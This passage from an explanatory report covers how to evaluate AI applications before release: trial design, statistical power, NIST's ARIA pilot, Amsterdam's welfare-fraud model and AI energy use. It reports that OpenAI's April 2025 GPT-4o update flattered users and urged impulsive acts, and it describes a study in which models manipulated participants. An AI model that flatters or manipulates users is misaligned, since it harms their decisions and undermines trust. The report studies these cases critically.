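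Since δ is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number needed, to 1,568 per group. If only 40% of people use a chatbot that improves its users' scores by 0.2 standard deviations, the average effect across the whole group falls to 0.08 and each group needs 2,450 people. Testing whether an application affects two equal-sized groups differently, such as older and younger tenants, takes about four times as many people as finding an overall effect of the same size. Kelly and colleagues want the accepted risk of a false alarm for new claims cut from 5% to 0.5%, which would raise the original 392 per group to about 666.

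For a yes-or-no outcome, σ² is roughly p(1 − p), where p is the share of people to whom the event happens. Suppose a council would normally owe a homelessness duty to 20% of the tenants in a trial, and the chatbot cuts this to 18%. That would matter a great deal to the council, but a trial would need about 6,000 tenants in each group to detect the reduction reliably.

Many studies are far smaller. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A study that splits 110 people into two equal groups has 80% power only for effects of about 0.53 standard deviations or more, so it could miss a moderate harm. Running an uninformative trial also treats its participants badly. Wilder and Zhou (2025) argue in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening Evaluation Standards* that researchers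 owe participants careful design and analysis because field experiments affect them directly.

### Rare harms

Even a large trial gives little information about harms that affect very few people. Suppose a harm affects each user independently with probability p. The chance that none of n participants suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. If none of the n participants is harmed, researchers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n.

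By the rule of three, a trial in which 1,000 people use an application without a serious incident is still consistent with an incident rate of up to 0.3%. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, and 0.3% of them would be 3.6 million people. The true rate could be zero, since the rule gives only an upper limit. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 would take a trial of 300,000 participants with no serious incidents.

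If one tenant in 500 takes a chatbot's advice as a reason to stop paying rent, the same arithmetic gives a 46% chance that none of 392 tenants using the chatbot would do so. And if one did stop paying, the researchers could not be sure that the chatbot was the cause, because some tenants in the control group would stop paying too. Rare harms that also happen without the application are therefore even harder to detect than the rule of three implies.

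Researchers can improve their chances of detecting a rare harm by recruiting people who are more likely to suffer it, such as tenants who are already behind with the rent, but this exposes vulnerable people to the risk. They can also measure a more common warning sign, such as misunderstanding the advice, which works only if the sign predicts the harm.

### Learning, reliance and persuasion

An experiment in a Turkish high school shows why the choice of outcome matters. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes, with nearly a thousand students in total, to practise mathematics with their usual books and notes (the control group), a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or a tutoring version designed to give hints without handing over the answers. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control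 group, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group, and the tutor group did about as well as the control group.

If the trial had ended with the practice session, both chatbots would have seemed successful. Asking the students would not have revealed the problem, because those who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. The researchers built the tutor for the experiment, so the trial tested it before deployment, although the underlying model, GPT-4, was already on sale. The trial covered four sessions at one school in 2023, so it does not show what effect a year of use would have or how a newer model would compare.

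The best-known trial on emotional reliance tested a product long after its release. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or free choice of topic). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

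The differences between the assigned versions were small and mixed. The voice versions at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Most clearly, people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever version they had. However, the trial did not randomise time spent, so, as in a survey, loneliness may have driven the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT made people lonelier. It could also have missed small differences. It had 80% power to detect differences of about 0.22 standard deviations between versions, with about 327 people in each, and 0.38 between combinations of version and topic, with about 109 in each.

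Sample size was much less of a problem for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Its researchers and university colleagues recruited 76,977 people in Britain for the experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Participants rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to change their mind, and rated it again. The researchers needed so many people because they wanted to compare ways of making a model persuasive, and the differences between those methods are smaller than the effect of the conversation itself.

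Extra training for persuasion raised models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. More than a third of the change in opinion remained a month later. The study covered models that were already public and versions that the researchers had trained themselves, so it was not a pre-launch test of one product. Its participants were also paid to have a political conversation. Outside an experiment, most people might leave the conversation, and a shift on a rating scale may not change how someone votes.

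In 2026, Google DeepMind extended this kind of test from persuasion to manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India who discussed public policy, money or health with an AI model. The model could manipulate when told to, and it changed some participants' beliefs and behaviour. The results differed between subjects and between countries, so a company that tests only Americans, or only political topics, could miss a problem elsewhere. The number of manipulative tactics a model used did not reliably predict whether it succeeded, so a benchmark that counts such tactics in transcripts would be a poor substitute for measuring their effect on people. Because the experiment examined what a model can do under hostile instructions, its results do not show how often the model manipulates customers who use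 it normally.

These experiments are also slow to repeat. Testers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in an afternoon, but to repeat a trial they must recruit new participants, and by then people have become more practised at using AI. All the models in the learning, reliance and persuasion experiments are now well behind the best available. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested a cheaper source of evidence. When companies release a product in stages, as they often do, they could choose at random who gets it first and use the people still waiting as a control group.

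### NIST's field tests

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot of NIST's programme of the same name. The programme combines field tests, in which people use an application in a realistic setting, with two other methods. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot.

All the applications were chatbots, and each performed at least one of three everyday tasks that stood in for something more serious. Discussing a television series without revealing the plot represented protecting private or dangerous information. Planning meals around a person's diet covered the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias. Planning a trip tested whether the chatbot would confidently state falsehoods. These substitutes let NIST study failures without exposing anyone to real danger, but a chatbot that avoids spoilers may still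 fail to protect a medical record.

Each application went through three levels of testing. In *model testing*, it received a fixed list of prompts, including requests for a hamburger and hot dog recipe for a vegetarian and for someone with coeliac disease. In *red teaming*, people attacked it, for example by trying to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In *field testing*, people used it for their own purposes until they felt they had what they needed, then filled in a questionnaire with questions about whether the information seemed accurate and complete, whether they trusted the application, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

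Seven annotators also labelled 508 of the conversations, making 964 initial judgements of risk (NIST, 2025). In 185 they found that the application had broken its rules, either by giving out something forbidden or by withholding something allowed, and in 445 that it had not. In 111 they could not tell, and in the other 223 an earlier answer had made the question unnecessary or impossible to settle. The judgements cover both ordinary conversations and deliberate attacks, so they do not show how often the applications would fail in normal use.

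NIST combined the labels and questionnaires into a score from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. It published three examples, each for a different application and task, and warned against comparing them with one another. Comparing the levels within each example is more useful:

| Level of testing | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
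| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

In every example, the overall score equals the worst of the three levels' scores, and the worst level was different each time. The meal planner did badly on the fixed prompts but fairly well with ordinary users, perhaps because few people ask for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", as one of the prompts did. The television guide did better on the fixed prompts than with ordinary users. A team that relied on fixed prompts alone would have worried too much about the meal planner and too little about the television guide.

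Users and annotators also disagreed. In the field tests, the meal planner's risk score was 2.03 based on users' answers and 3.56 based on annotators' labels, while the television guide's was 5.00 based on users' answers and 3.58 based on annotators' labels. Either group could be wrong, since a user may not notice a recipe's hidden allergen and an annotator may not know which plot twists the user had already seen.

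Despite its name, the ARIA pilot measured little of what happens to people after they use an application. The questionnaire recorded what users *intended* to do, and the field tests had no control group. NIST had promised measures of "technical and societal robustness" in *AI Evaluations*, its earlier overview of the programme, but the published examples include scores only for whether the applications were valid and reliable. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), whose first author was also the first author of ARIA's original plan, distinguishes an application's immediate outputs from the longer-term results of using it. By that distinction, the pilot mainly provided a fuller examination of outputs, with some evidence about how users received them.

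ARIA does not certify products. In an interview with GovCIO Media & Research for *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's Mark Przybocki said that a single number is often not enough to describe how well an AI system performs. In August 2026, NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a four-stage method that organisations can use to assemble their own tests. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) In September, it published a narrower manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. Developers can use both documents as guidance, but neither sets a pass mark for release.

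### Company A/B tests and the flattering chatbot

Technology companies routinely run randomised experiments. In an *A/B test*, a company randomly gives some users a new version of its product and compares their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one, usually without asking either group for specific consent. It might measure how often people return, how long they stay or how many press the thumbs-up button. These tests often take place before a general release, so they can serve as a last check.

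Such tests avoid the usual shortage of participants. With a million users in each group, a company has 80% power to detect a difference of 0.004 standard deviations. However, a huge sample gives precise results only for the outcomes the company chose to measure, and what pleases users in the short term may not be good for them.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began to withdraw it three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

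The update's scores on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user ratings may also have been part of the cause. OpenAI had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought this had weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. If so, the A/B test was a poor safeguard, because it measured the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded, and a model trained to please users would tend to do well on it.

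OpenAI needed to measure a different outcome, such as whether users made worse decisions after talking to the new version, or whether independent readers thought it had encouraged something harmful. A larger A/B test of the same outcomes would not have solved the problem. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its release checks, introduce an optional trial phase for some users, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results looked good.

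## Testing effects on groups and institutions

A randomised experiment that accurately compares individuals with and without an application can still mislead whoever is deciding on a general release, because almost everyone may have the application after release.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, so each has a 10% chance. Researchers give 100 randomly chosen applicants a chatbot that improves job applications, and 15 of them get jobs. The other 900 share the remaining 85 jobs, a success rate of 9.4%, so the measured benefit is 5.6 percentage points. Part of that benefit is a loss to the control group, whose chances fell because other people had the chatbot. If all 1,000 applicants used it, there would still be only 100 jobs, and each person's chance would again be 10%.

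### Interference between participants

The usual analysis of a trial assumes *no interference*, meaning that one participant's outcome does not depend on what the others get. Let zᵢ be 1 if person i gets the application and 0 if not, and let Yᵢ be that person's outcome. In principle the outcome could depend on everybody's assignment. The assumption is that only the person's own assignment matters:

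Yᵢ(z₁, z₂, …, zₙ) = Yᵢ(zᵢ)

The assumption that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome is reasonable for a blood pressure pill, since taking one does not change a neighbour's blood pressure. When the assumption holds, the difference between the two groups also estimates the difference between a world where everyone has the application and a world where nobody does. It fails in the job example, where the difference between the groups is 5.6 points but the difference between the two worlds is zero.

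Competition can make an application look better than it is, while advice that spreads from users to the control group can make it look worse.

Some effects also appear only at scale. Suppose a council office can answer 200 letters a day and receives 180. If a trial of a letter-writing chatbot added five a day, the office could still answer them all. If general release added 40, the backlog would grow by 20 letters every working day, including letters from tenants who never used the chatbot.

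Institutions may then adapt. An employer who receives a thousand polished applications might stop reading them and hire through personal contacts, which would hurt applicants who have none. The council might buy its own AI to sort the letters. A trial with a hundred users would be unlikely to provoke either response. A simulation can include many more people, but its results are only as reliable as its imitation of them.

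### Randomising offices, schools or towns

One remedy is to randomise whole sites. Wilder and Zhou point out that researchers may have to do this anyway, because staff often cannot confine an algorithm to selected individuals within a school or hospital. If everyone in a chosen town can use the chatbot, the measured effect includes competition between users, longer queues and changes in the council's habits. Use in one town must still not affect outcomes in another, so a trial of a job-hunting chatbot should avoid neighbouring towns whose residents compete for the same jobs.

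Researchers can also vary how many people get the chatbot, offering it to nobody in some towns, half the residents in others and everyone in the rest. They can then compare residents who weren't offered it in the half-covered towns with residents of the towns where nobody was. Any difference is the effect of other people's use, which an ordinary trial cannot measure.

Randomising sites takes many more participants. Tenants in the same town face similar rents and deal with the same council, so a fiftieth tenant from one town adds less information than a first tenant from another. The number of participants has to grow by a factor called the *design effect*:

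design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of people per site and ρ is the *intra-cluster correlation*, the share of the total variation in the outcome that lies between sites. With 50 people per site and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. A trial that needed 784 people to detect a small effect now needs about 2,705 people, or 55 sites.

Recruiting more people at each site does little to reduce the number of sites needed. With 500 people per site, the design effect is 25.95, so the trial needs more than 20,000 people across 41 sites. However many people each site recruits, the trial still needs at least 784 × 0.05, or about 40, sites. A trial with only one town in each group cannot separate the chatbot's effect from other differences between the two towns.

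In a *stepped-wedge* design, every site eventually gets the application, in random order. For example, 56 housing offices might start without a chatbot, and eight would switch to it each month until all have it after seven months. Researchers compare offices that have switched with those still waiting, and each office with its own earlier results. Managers often find this easier to accept than leaving half the offices out, and a small training team can handle eight offices at a time.

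Most of the observations with the chatbot come late in the trial and most of those without it come early, so the analysis has to allow for changes over time, such as a rise in evictions after winter. The design also schedules a full rollout before anyone knows whether the chatbot works, so a team using the design as a pre-deployment test should set a stopping rule in advance and check the results between steps.

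Many public bodies have only one site, so researchers often compare its results before and after a change. Wilder and Zhou consider this a weak design that researchers can improve by accounting for the earlier trend. Suppose an office made 30%, 26% and 22% of its decisions late in the three years before it introduced a chatbot, and 20% in the year after. That is below the earlier average of 26%, but if the trend had continued, the figure would have been 18%, so the chatbot may have slightly increased late decisions. Accounting for the trend in this way is called an *interrupted time series*, and it can still mislead if something else, such as housing law, changed at the same time.

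### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city shared the model and much of its data with MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their joint investigation appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful because a national algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In Amsterdam, caseworkers chose which applications to send to investigators, who could demand bank records and sometimes visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check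 in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more real errors. It forecast that the system would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to give each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits. They left out gender, nationality and, eventually, age, and tried to avoid close substitutes such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that allowed staff to trace scores to particular characteristics.

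In 2022 the team tested the model for bias by running it on about 11 months of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This was better than an ordinary replay because the team did not have to rely on old decisions to judge whether a flag was right.

The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. However, the size and even the direction of a bias can depend on how testers define it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the methodology behind the investigation, gives these figures for the first model:

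| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flags, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures. Dutch applicants fared worse on the last because flags on them were more often mistaken. The measures conflict because the share of applications that merited investigation differed between the groups. The figures imply that it was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. People judged which applications merited investigation, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation, so the true gap may have been different.

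Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It also applied the same measure to its caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction from the model, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

To correct the model, the team *reweighted* its training data, making some past cases count for more than others. In the standard version of this method, each case's weight is the share of cases with the same group and outcome that would be expected if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual share. Suppose that, of 1,000 past cases, 300 concern non-Western applicants and 500 merited investigation. If the two were unrelated, 150 cases would be expected to fit both descriptions. If 200 actually do, each of those 200 gets a weight of 150/200, or 0.75.

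After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which already disadvantaged parents, grew. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in simulated data modelled on health care. Reweighting made error rates more equal partly by making the model miss more cases in the group with more illness. When that group was a minority, these extra missed cases accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent improvement. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a team that looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

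Amsterdam had also consulted its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project. According to the city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam, it objected to risk factors such as year of birth, and to the lack of transparency and democratic control. It also thought that using so much personal data was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed some variables in response but continued. The council had no veto, and whether any such body can consent for a whole community is a separate question.

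The project's manager, Paul de Koning, thought the council was too emotional ever to give its approval. But its distrust may be common among people who depend on benefits. *Automatically disadvantaged* (Max Planck Society, 2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than others to accept AI decisions on benefits, even in return for a faster answer. People who did not receive benefits overestimated recipients' trust in AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A team of officials and data scientists could easily make the same mistake.

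In a 2023 pilot, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The journalists report that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that merited investigation. Its bias had also reversed, so that it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

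Lighthouse Reports offers a plausible explanation for the extra flags. More than half the cases in the training data merited investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. A threshold chosen on this data would be too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, since each group had fairly few wrong flags among the 1,600 applications.

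The city's summary on Openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. According to it, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer wrong flags, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' version seems better supported, because Lighthouse Reports published an analysis of totals that the city had calculated for it, while the city's summary gives no figures. However, the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

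The accounts also differ on whether there was a comparison group. The joint investigation describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If it did, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' decisions from an earlier period, on different applicants. Randomly assigning each week's applications to the model or the caseworkers would have given a fairer comparison, even within one city.

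In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

The test arguably worked, because the city found the problem after 1,600 applications and stopped, whereas other governments had discovered theirs after years of use. De Koning wanted to continue for perhaps another 12 months. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping was also a choice, since it returned applicants to caseworkers with their own biases.

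Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought it should never have tested the model on real applicants. He argued that balancing errors between two groups could leave smaller ones, such as migrant women, worse off without anyone noticing. More fundamentally, he doubted that a city has the right to judge people by patterns in other people's past behaviour. The city could partly answer the first objection by including more applicants and checking more groups, but it could not answer the second with any test result. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) likewise gives arguments for challenging governments' use of risk profiling.

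Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, complained that after years of work, officials had merely informed the council shortly before the pilot. She thought politicians should first have debated what kinds of profiling were justified. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) argue in *Hoe 'algoprudentie' kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* that existing law would not have settled this, because principles such as the duty to give reasons are too abstract to answer concrete questions about a model. They propose building up a body of reasoned judgements on individual cases. All three have ties to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that issues such judgements.

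### Impact assessments

Where no experiment is feasible, or before one starts, a team can write an impact assessment. Canada's federal government has one of the best-known versions, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which its departments must complete before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions. It works as follows:

1. The department answers a long online questionnaire about the project, the algorithm, the type of decision, the data and the likely effects on people's rights, health, finances and environment. Riskier answers earn more points, and the total is the raw impact score.
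2. It answers further questions about precautions, such as whom it has consulted and how it will check data for bias. These produce a separate mitigation score.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, the tool reduces the raw impact score by 15%.
4. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system at one of four levels. Level I covers effects that are minor, brief and reversible, and Level IV covers those that are very serious and irreversible.
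5. The level determines the safeguards. At Levels III and IV, for example, a person must make the final decision. The department publishes the assessment and must update it if the system's function or scope changes.

A system that scores 55% would start at Level III, but good precautions would move it down to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. The department answers the questions itself, so it has some incentive to be optimistic about both the risks and the precautions.

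The accuracy of such assessments is hard to check, partly because many of them predict nothing definite. A rating of "Level II", for example, is a judgement about how much care a system needs, and no later event could clearly prove it wrong. Officials can learn from a more specific forecast, such as that a chatbot will add no more than ten letters a day to an office's post, because it can turn out to be wrong.

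Before the Smart Check pilot, the city completed several assessments, including ones on data protection and human rights. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, it also predicted fewer needless investigations and reported that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. According to the journalists' figures, the pilot did not reduce needless investigations, and the more equal treatment did not last into live use. One case cannot show how often assessments are wrong, but it shows that a conscientious team can complete several and still be surprised by the results.

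### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people and institutions have come to depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

A council that introduces a housing chatbot can switch it off in the first week. Three years later, the council may have laid off its advisers, closed its telephone line and rewritten its procedures around the chatbot. If it then discovers that older tenants have stopped claiming help, it has to rebuild its advice service before it can withdraw the chatbot.

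Collingridge responded by favouring decisions that are easy to correct. For an AI application, this means introducing it in stages, measuring its effects at each one, and remaining able to go back. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, propose such staged decisions for public institutions, which might judge a system unready, ready for internal checks, ready for a limited pilot or ready for wider use. They draw on two AI tools in a large public school system. One estimated young children's body measurements from photographs, to identify those who might need help. Its developers had an early model within two months, but arranging data collection at additional schools took more than six months longer. Wider use also depended on having qualified staff to whom schools could refer the children it identified. A test of the model alone would not have revealed this need for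 staff, and a small pilot might not have either, if the few children it identified could all get appointments.

Releasing an application in stages therefore eases the dilemma but doesn't remove it, and the choice of stages matters. If a company releases a chatbot to 5% of people across a country, no office receives enough extra letters to fall behind. Releasing it to everyone in a few towns will make the problem visible in the queues there while most of the country can still avoid it. The council must also keep its old service running in the meantime, which costs money and makes the chatbot's savings look poor. Amsterdam could drop Smart Check quickly because it still had caseworkers who knew how to screen applications.

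## Measuring environmental effects before release

Most of an application's environmental effects come after release. A trial with a hundred tenants, for example, uses very little electricity. A team therefore has to combine what it can measure before release with forecasts of how people will use the application.

Running the application takes electricity and often water for cooling. Making the chips and training the model also affect the environment. The application may also change what people do, for example by saving tenants a drive to the housing office or helping an oil company find more oil.

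Before release, a team can meter the energy that test requests use. The model's developer can also meter the energy used in training, but usually has to estimate the environmental effects of making the chips. The team has to forecast the number of requests and most changes in behaviour, although a randomised trial can measure some of these changes, such as whether tenants given a chatbot make fewer trips.

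### Life-cycle assessment

*Life-cycle assessment* adds up a product's environmental effects, from the mining of its raw materials to its disposal. The international standards ISO 14040 and 14044 set out the method. For an AI application, it has four main steps:

1. Choose the *functional unit*, the amount of useful work to which the results apply, such as one answered request.
2. Draw the *system boundary*, which determines what counts. It might take in only the chips that run the model, or also the rest of the server, the cooling, the training and the factory that made the chips.
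3. Compile the *inventory*, a list of the electricity, water and materials that everything inside the boundary uses and the pollution it causes.
4. *Allocate* the shared burdens. One training run and one set of servers may serve billions of requests, and each request has to carry a share of them.

The choice of functional unit can change which application looks better. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) describes a proposal to count energy per successful goal, which is the energy used by all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of goals achieved. Suppose a small model uses 1 watt-hour (Wh) per attempt and succeeds one time in five, while a large model uses 3 Wh and succeeds nine times in ten. The small model uses less energy per attempt but more per success, at 5 Wh compared with about 3.3 Wh for the large model.

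Dividing a model's training energy among its requests requires a forecast of how much people will use it. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, according to Earth911's *Your AI carbon footprint*. If the model serves a trillion requests, that is 0.31 Wh per request, about as much energy as it takes to answer a short question. If it serves only a hundred billion, the training energy rises to 3.1 Wh per request, more than the answer itself uses.

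Comparisons of training and query electricity based on older models can mislead. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) calculates that ten days of chatbot queries, at 750 megawatt-hours a day, use more electricity than the estimated 7,200 megawatt-hours used to train GPT-4. At the same daily rate, queries would take more than a year to use as much electricity as training Grok 4 did.

### Calculating the running cost

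The daily emissions from running an application are

CO₂ per day = energy per request × requests per day × data-centre overhead × carbon intensity of the grid

The overhead is the data centre's total electricity use divided by what its computers use, so an overhead of 1.2 means that cooling and other needs add 20% to the computers' electricity use. The carbon intensity is the CO₂ that power stations emit for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) they supply.

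Suppose a chatbot uses 0.3 Wh per request and answers a million requests a day. That comes to 300 kWh a day, which an overhead factor of 1.2 raises to 360 kWh. On a grid that emits 0.4 kg of CO₂ per kWh, the chatbot would cause 144 kg of emissions a day, or about 53 tonnes a year. A council's chatbot with 1,000 requests a day would cause 144 grams a day.

Some requests use far more energy than others. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it replies. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Microsoft researchers Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) estimated that such a long answer takes about 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one. An *agent* carries out a task in many steps and calls the model at each one. Bahi's *TokWatt* (2026), a database of 134 published estimates, puts the energy for one coding-agent task at about 440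 times that for a short chat answer. The table applies these multiples to the same illustrative chatbot, changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Electricity per day | CO₂ per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 kWh | 144 kg |
| Overhead of 1.1 | 330 kWh | 132 kg |
| Grid five times cleaner | 360 kWh | 29 kg |
| Ten times as many requests | 3,600 kWh | 1,440 kg |
| 10% of answers long | 792 kWh | 317 kg |
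| All answers long | 4,680 kWh | 1,872 kg |
| 1% of requests go to an agent | 1,940 kWh | 776 kg |
| 10% of requests go to an agent | 16,160 kWh | 6,470 kg |

For a given number of requests, the share sent to agents affects the daily energy total most and is also the least certain input, so estimating it is a better use of a team's time than refining the overhead figure. Bahi's range for one agent task is 60 to 290 Wh, so sending 1% of requests to an agent could bring the daily total to between about 1,000 and 3,400 kWh.

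### Published measurements

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured Google's own servers in May 2025. The median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh. AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, and the processors and memory around them used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines, which Google keeps ready for busy periods, and data-centre overhead added 0.02 Wh each. The prompt also consumed 0.26 mL of water and emitted 0.03 g of CO₂e, which expresses greenhouse gases as the amount of CO₂ with the same warming effect. These figures exclude training, users' devices and outside networks. When the researchers counted only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres, they got 0.10 Wh.

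The 0.24 Wh figure already includes overhead, so adding overhead in the formula would count it twice. The figure is also a median, which Google chose because a few very demanding prompts would raise the average. The median describes a typical prompt well, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would leave out most of the energy the demanding ones use.

*Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), by the French developer Mistral AI, reports a life-cycle assessment that included the manufacture of servers. By January 2025, after 18 months of use, the company's Large 2 model had caused emissions of 20,400 tonnes of CO₂e and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water. A reply of 400 *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process, caused emissions of 1.14 g of CO₂e and consumed 45 mL of water. Mistral did not publish the energy used per reply.

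The reported emissions of a Mistral reply are 38 times those of a Gemini prompt, partly because the companies used different accounting methods. Google used a *market-based* carbon intensity of 94 g per kWh, which credits the company for the clean electricity it buys. Its *location-based* figure, which ignores those purchases, was 345 g per kWh. Mistral used the location-based method. Using that method for Google would raise its emissions to about 0.09 g per prompt, which still leaves a twelvefold gap. The models, the length of the replies and the treatment of hardware also differ, and nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributes.

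The evidence on agents, from 2026, is newer but narrower. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 calls to the model, and about 96% of the tokens came from the agent rereading its own earlier work. He estimated that each prompt used 150 Wh. Bahi's reference value for an agent task is the same estimate, so it does not independently confirm Hausfather's figure. Hausfather knew his token counts exactly but had to assume the energy per token, because Anthropic does not publish it.

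Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the energy use of a whole server while an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, attempted 50 software tasks one at a time. Each task used about 830 Wh. Competition mathematics problems used 87 Wh each with the reasoning mode on and 50 Wh with it off. The energy per token was almost identical in both modes, so the extra energy use came from longer answers.

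Those 87 Wh are nearly 20 times Bahi's reference value of 4.7 Wh for a reasoning answer, probably mainly because Luo and colleagues' server handled one problem at a time, whereas a commercial service answers many users at once on the same chips. When they sent the server 16 chat requests a second instead of one, the energy per token fell by a factor of 3.2. Oviedo and colleagues found that estimates based on tests without such sharing had overstated the energy use of real services by 4 to 20 times.

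Counting only the AI chips, by contrast, makes the energy estimate too low. Luo and colleagues found that it missed 41% to 45% of the server's energy use. Because a laboratory test before release can err in either direction, the team should meter the whole server under roughly the load it expects after release.

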